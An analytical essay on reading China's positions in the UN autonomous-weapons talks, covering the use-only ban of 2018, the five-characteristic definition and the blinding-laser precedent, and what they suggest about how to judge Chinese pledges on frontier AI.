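# How to Read Chinese Pledges to Limit AI: Lessons from China's Position on Autonomous Weapons

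## The Geneva weapons talks and the questions to ask of a pledge

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack their own targets. In April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would still leave every state free to develop and produce them. The talks have not yet produced a treaty, but they have left a long public record of the limits China says it would accept on one military use of artificial intelligence. That record interests people who want to know what limits Beijing might accept on AI more widely.

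### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. "Conventional" here means not nuclear, chemical or biological. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the treaty consists of a framework convention, which sets out general provisions, and protocols, which contain the prohibitions. Five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

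Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) requires states that join to accept at least two of its protocols and lets them decline the rest. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties as of March 2025, including China. Of these, 111 had accepted the laser protocol and 99 the one on leftover explosives.

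UNODA's summaries of the protocols cover how armies use weapons, clearing up afterwards and, for mines and blinding lasers, transfer to others. They don't mention development or production. Proposing a ban on use alone is therefore fairly ordinary in this forum, and a delegation that does so may be following the treaty's usual approach as much as protecting its own arms industry.

Any party to the treaty may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General, who acts as the treaty's depositary, asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it, and convenes one if a majority agrees and it includes at least eighteen parties. The parties may also take up a proposal at a Review Conference, which they now hold every five years. An adopted protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it.

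Each state's veto comes from the way the parties run their meetings. Those articles do not provide for one, and the word "consensus" does not appear in the treaty. When the parties set the terms for their expert group on autonomous weapons, for instance, they told it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", as quoted in the group's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Consensus here means that no state present objects, so a single country can block a proposal, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch complained in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

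Its complaint followed the Review Conference of December 2021, where Russia and Cuba blocked Ireland's modest, widely supported proposal for informal consultations on the incendiary-weapons protocol. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally, as Varella (2024) described in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Russia raised the question of observers again on 16 November 2026, the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

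Under the consensus rule, a delegation can support a treaty knowing that Russia or the United States will block it, and a delegation that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another objects. Support voiced under consensus is therefore weaker evidence of a state's intentions than the same support in a body that can outvote objectors. A state's choice of forum is also evidence. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that states should negotiate on autonomous weapons elsewhere, as they had done for the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia calls any other forum counterproductive, and China calls the CCW the most appropriate one.

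That preference does not prove bad faith. Britain also described the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (United Nations). A treaty that the main military powers did not join would not bind them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

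Autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. A draft definition in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under this draft, a weapon can still meet the definition if a person set its target parameters beforehand.

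The clearest example is a close-in weapon system, typically a radar-guided gun on a warship. The crew switches it on and sets what counts as a threat. The gun then detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot.

A remotely piloted drone is different because its pilot, who may be a continent away, looks at the picture and decides whether to shoot. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, made the same distinction in its explainer on the November 2026 conference and noted that some autonomous weapons use no AI. It also explained that the distinction troubles lawyers because whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself is autonomous, like the ship's gun, even if it looks like a piloted drone.

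States have argued about the definition of autonomous weapons throughout the talks. In 2018, some delegations held that existing weapons were outside the discussion, while others said that the systems in question already existed. They also discussed whether close-in weapon systems fell under the mandate, whether a manual override excluded a weapon, and whether a weapon had to be lethal to count. The answers determine which weapons a ban would cover. China's definition lists five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon's operation once it has begun.

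### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The parties first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and its members are government delegations. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, among them that the law of armed conflict applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

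A majority of states at the 2021 Review Conference wanted to negotiate a treaty, Human Rights Watch reported, but a few military powers objected and the group was given a mandate to "consider proposals". In 2023 the parties gave it the firmer task of drafting the elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes, and the text lost a good deal, including its references to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The Review Conference of November 2026 gave the group two more years to work on an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress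 on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

In late 2025, China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to agree first on which weapons they were discussing and what a rule should cover, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). In the same speech, the delegation urged all countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, an activity that a ban on use would not restrict.

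This could be a sensible order of work, since countries have to agree on what they are banning before they can ban it. It could also be a way of putting off a treaty indefinitely. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China has kept up a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### Why people compare the weapons talks with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation, on a very large number of chips, in which a model learns from data. American companies or their government might agree to slow these runs or cap their size, but they would want to know whether Chinese developers would do the same. All such proposals therefore depend on what Beijing would accept and whether others could rely on its word. China has no long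 record of keeping or breaking limits on frontier training. The nearest substitute is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where China has had to say repeatedly, in front of rivals, what limits it would set on one application of AI.

China offered a restraint pledge there, meaning a state's public statement that it will not do something it could do, or that it favours a rule against it. A government that only says it favours a treaty, unlike one that promises not to build a weapon, has made no promise it could break until the treaty exists. China's statement of April 2018 was of this kind, so China could have gone on to build and even use such weapons without contradicting its literal words, though doing so would have looked bad.

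One hypothesis is that China will treat limits on frontier AI as it has treated limits on autonomous weapons. It would warmly support them in general terms, but exclude development, define the restricted systems so narrowly that few qualify, and make the starting date depend on other states. A Chinese commitment that covered model training, or that applied to systems Chinese companies already run, would be evidence against this hypothesis.

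The weapons pledge could also be a poor basis for the pattern, for two reasons. It may be broader, or require China to give up more, than its critics suppose. Or its narrowness may come from the CCW's use-based protocols and consensus rule, which would make it weak evidence of how China would behave in a bilateral deal with Washington or under a different kind of treaty.

The guiding principles give a further reason for caution. The 2018 list, which the group adopted by consensus with China taking part, includes the principle that nothing done under the CCW should hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The delegations had deliberately kept the general technology outside the scope of the talks, and frontier AI falls into that category.

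### Six questions

The same questions apply to Chinese statements on weapons or AI, and to American ones.

1. What exactly did the government say, and which activities do the words cover, out of research, development, production, deployment and use?
2. How does the government define the thing it would limit, and does any system that exists or is on the way fit the definition?
3. What would the state give up by keeping the pledge?
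4. What has the state done since, in its votes, its negotiating and its own programmes?
5. How does the pledge compare with what other states have promised on the same subject, and with what this state has promised on other weapons?
6. Which features of the case would still be present if the subject were frontier AI?

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a convenient test case because its text is short and the disputes about it are old. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so a laser built to measure distance falls outside it even if it could damage an eye.

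It is harder to judge how much the states sacrificed. The parties adopted the protocol before any army had used such a weapon, and the ICRC cites it as proof that early action works. A sceptic can argue from the same timing that the states gave up something none of their armies had come to depend on. Both may be right, since a ban that requires little sacrifice can still work if it stops a weapon before armies rely on it. But its success is weak evidence that the same governments would give up a capability they already valued.

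## Find the exact words and the activities they cover

Between December 2016 and April 2018, China took three positions on an autonomous-weapons treaty. It backed a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, then circulated a paper that omitted the protocol, and a few days later called in a spoken statement for a protocol banning their use. Later accounts often summarize this as "China supports a ban on killer robots". To judge that summary, a reader needs the exact wording, the form in which China delivered it, and a list of the activities it covers.

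### The position paper of December 2016

China gave its fullest written support for a treaty in *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). In it, China supports "the development" of "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use ...", similar to the blinding-laser protocol, to fill a gap in the law. Anyone searching the English text for "development" will find this sentence, where the word refers to developing a treaty, not weapons.

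China made serious legal arguments for the proposal. It doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and it stated flatly that the weapon could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing expected civilian harm against military gain. It also expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. It argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve this because they differ from state to state and are not binding. Sixteen months later, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel still rejected any new law on the subject.

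China warned in the paper that "the development and use of LAWS" would lower the cost of war and make wars more frequent, but the remedies it proposed cover only use. Its protocol would deal with use, and until there was a solution China asked states only to be cautious "in their use", especially around civilians. The phrase "issues related to the use" could describe either a ban or a set of rules for lawful use. The comparison with blinding lasers points towards a ban, because the protocol on those weapons is a prohibition.

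Summaries easily lose these distinctions. The policy database AGORA hosts an unofficial copy of China's paper with a machine-written summary in which China "supports a legally binding protocol". The summary doesn't mention use, and AGORA marks it as unreviewed. AGORA also lists the paper as "enacted" by the Chinese central government, although a position paper does not enact anything.

### The position paper of April 2018

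China submitted another position paper for the expert group's session of 9–13 April 2018. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the two papers within days. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) pointed out that the new paper no longer expressed support for a protocol. China now wrote of "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and again urged states to avoid indiscriminate use against civilians. It also set out five characteristics a weapon would need to count as a LAWS, and opposed any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology".

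The omission is hard to interpret. Leaving a proposal out of a paper is different from withdrawing it, and the session's agenda suggests an innocent explanation. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegates spent the first two days on how to characterise the weapons and reached the options for responding to them only on the Friday. A paper written mainly for the debate on definitions could reasonably have left the treaty for later. But the paper did discuss the law, and could have repeated the 2016 sentence. Kania thought the change reflected a preference for keeping options open.

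A study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes China as "continuing to endorse" a binding instrument in 2018, which seems to contradict Kania's account. The two are compatible because Kania was describing the April paper, while the study covers the whole year, including what the delegation said on the last day of the session. A claim about China's position should therefore give the date and the document it is based on.

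### The statement of 13 April 2018

That Friday, China's delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new, succinct CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a speakers' list from the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, shows China speaking twice that day, third and again near the end. China probably called for the protocol the first time, because campaigners said that afternoon that they had heard the call in the morning. "Ban" is firmer than "issues related to the use", so in this respect China had gone further than in 2016.

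The official record is little help here because the chair's summary doesn't attribute positions to named states. According to the summary, "other delegations" thought new binding provisions were necessary, and someone suggested a moratorium on developing LAWS. China had asked for a protocol, but nothing supports crediting it with the moratorium proposal too, and its answer to campaigners on the same day suggests that it didn't make that proposal.

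The best-known accounts come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the coalition, compiled its report from statements posted online and notes that four people took in the room. She also pointed readers to the UN's audio recordings, which are the best source for the exact words. If the delegate spoke Chinese, the English quotation is an interpreter's translation, and the Chinese audio is better evidence of what the delegate said.

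Campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what it meant by "use", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that same day that China had confirmed its call was "limited to use only". *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) describes China as supporting a ban on use "but not development or production". Both are the campaign's paraphrases of a reply that it received itself, but there are two good reasons to believe them. The campaign wanted major military powers on its side, so it had no motive to invent a limit on China's support. Wareham also announced the limit in an open session, where Chinese diplomats could have corrected her.

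The coalition urged governments to prevent "the development, production and use" of these weapons, so China had backed a ban on only one of the three activities. The coalition still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 countries to 26 that week. Wareham's annex marks China with an asterisk and explains the limit beneath, but a footnote in the body of her report names the same 26 states without an asterisk. PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), from a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign, counted China without qualification among four newcomers that had brought the ban's supporters to 26. Kania quoted the limit in her opening paragraph, then two paragraphs later counted 26 countries in support of a ban on "killer robots".

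Each writer in this chain needed a number, which can't express a condition, and none of them lied. The count also doesn't show how long China had held a similar view. Wareham's list dates China's support to 13 April 2018, but China had backed a protocol in a paper dated 12 December 2016, the same date the list gives for the support of Panama, Peru and Argentina.

Kania noted that on the day of the statement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest was consistent with the statement, which did not restrict testing.

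### What each form of statement is worth

The three documents differ in form as well as content. One way to rank the forms is by how firmly each binds the government and how sure an outsider can be of its exact wording.

| Form | What it is good evidence of | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty the state has joined | A legal obligation in an agreed text | Definitions, exceptions declared on joining, activities left out |
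| Vote | A choice that other states saw and recorded | Whether the resolution binds anyone, and how the state explained its vote |
| Written paper | Wording that the government approved in advance | Whether the next paper repeats it |
| Oral statement | The position on that day | The recording, the interpretation, any clarification |
| Readout (a government's own summary of a meeting) | What that government wants the public to believe was agreed | The other side's readout |
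| Remark by another government | What that government heard, or wants others to think it heard | Its interest in the matter, and any confirmation |

By this ranking, the strongest evidence in this forum of a Chinese limit on a weapon is China's membership of the protocols. In a working paper for the parties, China (2025) describes itself as a full party to the convention and all five protocols and claims to have fulfilled its obligations faithfully. Anyone can look up the membership, but the claim of faithful fulfilment is the government's own, and putting it in a written paper doesn't verify it.

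China's clearest call for a ban on autonomous weapons appears in an oral statement, but not in the written paper from a few days earlier. When a speech goes further than a paper, a sensible reader takes the speech as evidence of policy on that date and looks for the next written text. In late 2025, China's written position still supported a binding instrument on the condition that the time was ripe.

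The ranking measures how firm a commitment is, not how much a government gives up. A treaty can firmly prohibit something a state never wanted to do. Low-ranking evidence can also settle what a high-ranking text means. The delegation's reply to the campaign was private and reported by someone else, and nobody could hold China to it as a promise, but it is the best guide to what China meant by "ban the use".

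### Comparing the Chinese and English texts

Many Chinese documents at the UN exist in both Chinese and English, and the two versions are worth comparing. The English edition of China (2025) says that "the development and application of AI in the military domain" should serve peace and comply with international law. This phrase names two activities. The Chinese edition names only one, because the verb *fazhan* (发展, "to develop") has a single object, the applications of AI in the military domain. A literal translation would be "developing military applications of AI". An English reader might conclude that China had accepted standards for developing the technology and separate standards for applying it. The difference matters little here because the sentence only describes how things should be, but in a treaty it could decide whether a laboratory was covered.

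The most important words include *shiyong* (使用, use), *yanfa* (研发, research and development), *yanzhi* (研制, developing a thing up to the point of building it), *shengchan* (生产, production) and *bushu* (部署, deployment). *Yingyong* (应用), usually translated as "application", is difficult because it can mean either putting something to use or a whole field of uses. *Fazhan* (发展) can mean development in general, as in economic development, but the Chinese title of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses it for developing weapons.

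The main verb matters as much as the activity. In a working paper for the expert group, China (2022) called on countries to "develop and use" military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This covers development, so someone quoting it could fairly say that China wants restraint there, but a government can develop anything prudently. China has applied its strongest verb, "ban", to the narrowest activity, and when it has mentioned development it has used verbs that forbid nothing. A quotation that combines the activity from one text with the verb from another would describe a pledge that China has not made.

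### From research to use

A weapon usually passes through six stages that arms-control treaties treat separately. Research establishes whether something is possible. Development produces a design and tests prototypes. Production makes the weapon in quantity, and stockpiling keeps it ready. Transfer passes it to another country or group, and use means attacking somebody with it. A use-only ban forbids use but allows research, development, production and stockpiling.

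In April 2018, delegates used a slightly different sequence of stages because they were asking where a human could exercise control. According to the chair's summary, the stages were research and development, testing and review, "deployment, command and control", and "use and abort". Some delegates wanted to add an earlier stage for national policy and the decision to buy, and a later one for assessing how the weapon had performed.

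China's statement doesn't settle whether deploying an autonomous weapon counts as using it. Suppose a navy sends an autonomous submarine on patrol with live torpedoes and orders to sink whatever matches a list, and nothing does. One lawyer could say the navy has not used the weapon because it attacked nothing. Another could say the use began when the crew activated it, since no human decision remained after that. Accounts of China's clarification mention only development and production, not deployment.

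It is also unclear whether the 2018 statement covers transfer. The 2016 paper used the blinding-laser protocol, which bans transfer, as its model. Taken literally, "use only" would leave out transfer, so the 2018 statement may have covered fewer activities than the 2016 paper while using a firmer verb. But the diplomats may have been answering a question about development and production, and may have had no view on exports.

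### Protocol IV and the ZM-87

China chose the blinding-laser protocol, Protocol IV, as its model. Article 1 bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses, and covers transfer to both states and non-state bodies. Article 2 requires precautions when armies use other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that happens as a side effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or storing blinding lasers, and it has no system of inspection.

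China had such a weapon when the parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs that year and offered it for export. Its sales material listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as one of the laser's main purposes and claimed a range of two to three kilometres. China could have blocked the protocol under the consensus rule but did not, and it formally accepted the text in 1998. By accepting it, China gave up the right to use or sell a weapon that one of its own companies was marketing. This makes Protocol IV a better test than a ban on a weapon that did not exist, although Norinco's laser was a minor product.

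According to secondary accounts, China built about 22 units and ended production around 2000. If so, it stopped making a weapon that the protocol still allowed it to make. The ban on transfer may explain why, since it closed the export market that Norinco was pursuing, and an army has little reason to buy a weapon that it isn't allowed to fire. But the short production run could also mean that the Chinese army never wanted many. The protocol doesn't require countries to declare their stocks, so outsiders can't check these figures or find out what happened to the units already built.

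In 2003 American officials said that North Korea had pointed a laser at two US Army helicopters near the inter-Korean border, and press reports suggested it was a ZM-87. Even if it was, China could have sold the weapon before it was bound by the protocol's ban on transfers.

There is even less evidence about use. There is no confirmed case of Chinese forces blinding anybody with a ZM-87, but China has not fought a major war since it accepted the protocol, so it has had few occasions to. Its forces kept an interest in lasers, and in 2015 Chinese military media showed soldiers with hand-held models. In May 2018, three weeks after the Geneva statement, the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it. Even if the accusation was true, a temporary injury from a device of unknown purpose would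 not clearly breach a rule about weapons designed to blind permanently.

The ZM-87 is therefore mild evidence that a ban on use and transfer can also discourage production. It is little evidence that such a ban would have the same effect on a weapon that an army considers central to its plans.

### Arguments for and against banning only use

The case for a use-only ban is strongest where the underlying technology has many civilian purposes. Pascale Fung, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was one of the experts who addressed the April 2018 session. She described military-funded AI that people had adapted for civilian speech recognition, autonomous flight and object recognition. Another expert, Missy Cummings of Duke University, said that the civilian world dominated AI and that armed forces were going to companies for help. Software that recognises lorries could serve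 a car maker or a missile designer, so a ban on developing it for missiles would be hard to write without also restricting its development for cars. Delegates insisted that regulation should avoid restricting civilian technology, and China took the same position in its April paper.

A ban on use is also easier to verify than a ban on development. Inspectors checking development would have to examine code and training data in laboratories that no military power is likely to open, while an attack leaves wreckage and witnesses. A ban that nobody can check may put the states that obey it at a disadvantage.

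The advantage is smaller than it looks for autonomous weapons, because the wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the weapon chose the target. The same drone might fly under a pilot's control in one attack and select its own targets in the next. An outside observer would need the drone's records to tell the attacks apart, and the state that launched it would hold them.

A ban on use can also indirectly affect earlier stages. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, requires a state that studies or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. If a protocol banned the use of LAWS, a state that reviewed such a weapon honestly would find during development that its use was prohibited. But the state could still build it, and China wrote in 2016 that such reviews had no binding legal force.

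Critics of use-only bans argue that a state can break them too quickly. Once it has designed, built and stored a weapon and trained people to operate it, it can use the weapon on the first day of a war, before anyone has time to respond. Without these preparations, it would need years, and others may notice. Rivals of a state with a stockpile can foresee this in peacetime, so they will probably build their own stockpiles despite its promise. Mutual fear might then preserve the use ban, but the ban will have done nothing to prevent an arms race.

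Another objection is that human control, which a use ban is meant to help secure, depends partly on decisions made during development. Delegates in April 2018 noted that hardware and software must be designed so that an operator can exercise control. If engineers leave out the means to interrupt a weapon, commanders cannot add it during battle. Delegates therefore suggested making human control a design requirement for all future weapons, which would be a rule about development.

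I would rank these arguments differently depending on the weapon, but for one that armies can build cheaply and in secret, the objection about stockpiles seems the strongest of them.

### The same stages for an AI model

An AI model also goes through stages, but they don't correspond exactly to those of a weapon. Developers train the model and test it for abilities and faults. They often use it inside the company first, for example to write software or help with research. They may then release it for others to use, either as an online service that they control or by publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the model.

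| Weapon activity | China's statement of April 2018 | Protocol IV on blinding lasers | Nearest stage for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Not covered | Not covered | Research on designs and training methods |
| Development, including tests | Not covered | Not covered | Training and testing |
| Production | Not covered | Not covered | Copying the weights, which costs almost nothing |
| Stockpiling | Not covered | Not covered | Keeping the weights on the developer's servers |
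| Transfer | Not covered if "use only" is literal | Banned | Release, above all publishing the weights |
| Deployment | Unclear | Unclear before the weapon is fired | Internal use, or switching on a public service |
| Use | Would be banned, for weapons that meet the definition | Banned | Internal use and use by others |

The production row shows a large difference between weapons and AI models. A factory must build every drone, so a limit on production restrains an army even after the design is finished. Almost all of the effort in an AI model goes into training the first copy, and no long manufacturing stage follows for a treaty to interrupt. A pledge that doesn't limit training therefore leaves more unrestricted than the equivalent pledge on a weapon.

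Internal use appears twice in the table because it has no good counterpart in the life of a weapon. A company running many copies of an unreleased model to do its research is using it in the ordinary sense of the word, and harm can occur even earlier, during testing. Yet a regulator who thinks in terms of products might count all of this as development. If a government promised to control the "deployment" of dangerous models, its officials could mean the launch of a public service, while a foreign reader might assume that the promise also covered work inside the company. The campaigners' question from April 2018 applies here with small changes. Does the pledge cover training and models that the developer keeps to itself, and who will put the answer in writing?

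## Test the definition against real weapons

In April 2018, China proposed a ban on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Its position paper of that month lists five characteristics of such weapons, and China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the list with slight rewording. How far the ban would restrict an army depends mostly on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under it, or only one.

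### The five characteristics

Under the 2022 wording, a weapon is lethal if it has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". An unarmed reconnaissance drone is therefore outside the definition, however independently it flies. China defended this condition by arguing that the CCW was not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that straying from lethality would depart from the treaty's purpose. China's own model, the blinding-laser protocol, is an awkward precedent for that argument because it covers a weapon that does not kill.

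Autonomy means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Because of the word "entire", one human approval halfway through the mission would take the weapon outside the definition. It is less clear whether launching the weapon is part of the process. If it is, no weapon could qualify, because somebody always launches it. China wrote in 2022 that autonomy helps a weapon to accomplish missions "assigned by human beings", which suggests that giving the order does not count as intervention.

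Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The 2018 text, as Kania quoted it, refers to terminating "the device", while the 2022 text refers to terminating "the operation". Neither version covers cases such as a timer that makes the weapon destroy itself after an hour, or a stop command that enemy jamming would block.

A weapon kills indiscriminately if it carries out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The 2018 paper used the heading "indiscriminate effect" for this.

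The last characteristic, evolution, requires the weapon to learn by itself from its surroundings and expand its abilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations". A weapon doesn't evolve in this sense if engineers train its software in advance and then freeze it. The condition also depends on whose expectations count, and a manufacturer could always claim to have foreseen what its product learned. China seems to have recognised the problem, since it invited states in 2022 to propose more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

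The list also served a different purpose in each paper. In 2018 it described lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon without these characteristics fell outside the talks. In 2022 China used the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, and added a class of "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. States would therefore have some duties for supervised weapons that the 2018 description had excluded. This widened China's position, although China added that the two classes would not prejudge the definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

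### All five, or any one?

In paragraph 11 of the 2022 paper, China wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. In paragraph 12, it wrote that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and that states could work towards a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems".

The case for requiring all five characteristics rests on the second passage, where "such weapons systems" refers back to weapons with all five, the only weapons China proposed to prohibit. On this reading, "not limited to" narrows the ban further, because any additional characteristic would be another condition a weapon had to meet.

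The first argument for "any one" rests on the word "clearly". China said that weapons with all five characteristics are clearly dangerous, which leaves open that a weapon with only three is dangerous too. "Not limited to" would then leave room for other grounds of prohibition. The best support comes from paragraph 13, where China described acceptable weapons as "always under human control", open to suspension by people "at any time", and compliant with the basic rules on protecting civilians. A weapon that nobody can stop doesn't meet that description, even if it is accurate and doesn't learn. If every autonomous weapon is either acceptable or unacceptable, this one must be unacceptable.

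The ban's scope depends heavily on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. Lethality alone can't be enough, or the ban would cover every rifle. A lethal weapon with some autonomous function may have or lack each of the other four, which gives sixteen possible combinations. The ban covers one of these if a weapon needs all five characteristics, and fifteen if any one of the other four is enough.

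The UN issued the paper only in English, so its records have no official Chinese version that might settle the question. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, read the criteria as cumulative in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), and found that China had kept them unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions. Requiring all five criteria is the better reading of the sentence that proposes the ban, but it means that a precise weapon that nobody can stop would be neither banned nor acceptable. A journalist could ask a Chinese diplomat whether the ban covers a weapon that meets four of the five.

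### Five real systems and one imagined weapon

The close-in gun on a warship is a useful first test because its crew watches it and can switch it off. An existing land-based defence against rockets and mortar shells, which delegates discussed in April 2018, works in a similar way.

The Harpy is an Israeli drone with a warhead, and Israel sold some to China in the 1990s. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. Public descriptions suggest that the crew of the original version does not guide it after launch and cannot call it back.

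Delegates in 2018 also discussed an autonomous underwater vessel then under development. According to the chair's summary for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, it would carry sonar, torpedoes and a copy of the ship registry. The vessel would compare its sonar readings with the registry and withhold or divert its torpedoes if the detected ship turned out to be civilian.

The last two real cases are Chinese. China showed the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, at its military parade in October 2019 but did not disclose how much its software decides. The other case is the kind of drone swarm that the Chinese air force set out to evaluate in its 2018 contest. Kania describes the swarms as fully autonomous, which settles one characteristic in the definition but leaves the rest open, including whether the drones would be armed.

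The imagined weapon is an armed drone that attacks everyone it meets, ignores all commands after launch and learns abilities its makers did not foresee.

| Weapon | Lethal | Autonomous throughout | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Does the ban apply if all five are needed? | Does it apply if one besides lethality is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | No | No |
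| Harpy, original version | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met | No | Yes |
| Torpedo-armed autonomous vessel | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| GJ-11 combat aircraft | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Autonomous drone swarm | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if armed |
| Imagined weapon | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Yes | Yes |

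If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban certainly covers only one of the six weapons, the imagined one, and certainly excludes four. If lethality and one other characteristic are enough, the ban covers the Harpy, the imagined weapon, and the swarm if its drones are armed. It certainly excludes only the close-in gun.

Some of these entries are debatable. The Harpy is listed as "not indiscriminate" because it attacks only radars, but it recognises their signal, not the operator's legal status, so it might strike a civilian radar with a similar signal. The GJ-11 is listed as "not met" in the same column because it is built to carry weapons to particular targets rather than to kill regardless of target. A sceptic might put "unknown" there, since China hasn't published the aircraft's targeting software.

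Apart from whether the swarm is armed, all the unknowns concern software or operating procedure. A foreign observer can photograph a warhead but can't see whether a stop command exists or whether the software keeps learning in the field. Even on the broad reading, applying the ban would often depend on the owner's account of its weapon.

### Why two characteristics do most of the narrowing

China's fourth characteristic, that the weapon kills indiscriminately, narrows the ban most, because the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC regards this rule as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the protocol.

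This condition also reversed China's earlier argument. In 2016 China gave the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians as a reason for new law on all autonomous weapons, but by 2018 it had made that failing part of the definition. If a government says its weapon can distinguish targets and the claim is accepted, the weapon falls outside the definition and the government no longer has to answer China's old objection.

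The Chinese army's dictionary of military terms, which Kania quoted, defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, "distinguish" and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that works this way can't be one that kills regardless of target, so it can't be the weapon China would ban in Geneva. The dictionary entry dates from 2011 and was not written for the Geneva talks, so it shows only what the army had in mind as a useful weapon.

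The requirement that a weapon be impossible to terminate narrows the ban to weapons commanders do not want, because such a weapon might attack their own troops with no means of stopping it. Kania thought the Chinese military especially unlikely to accept one, because its command culture is centralised and it hesitates to trust even human subordinates with much freedom. She expected it to be more comfortable having a person supervise the weapon than approve each attack, but still to insist on being able to control it.

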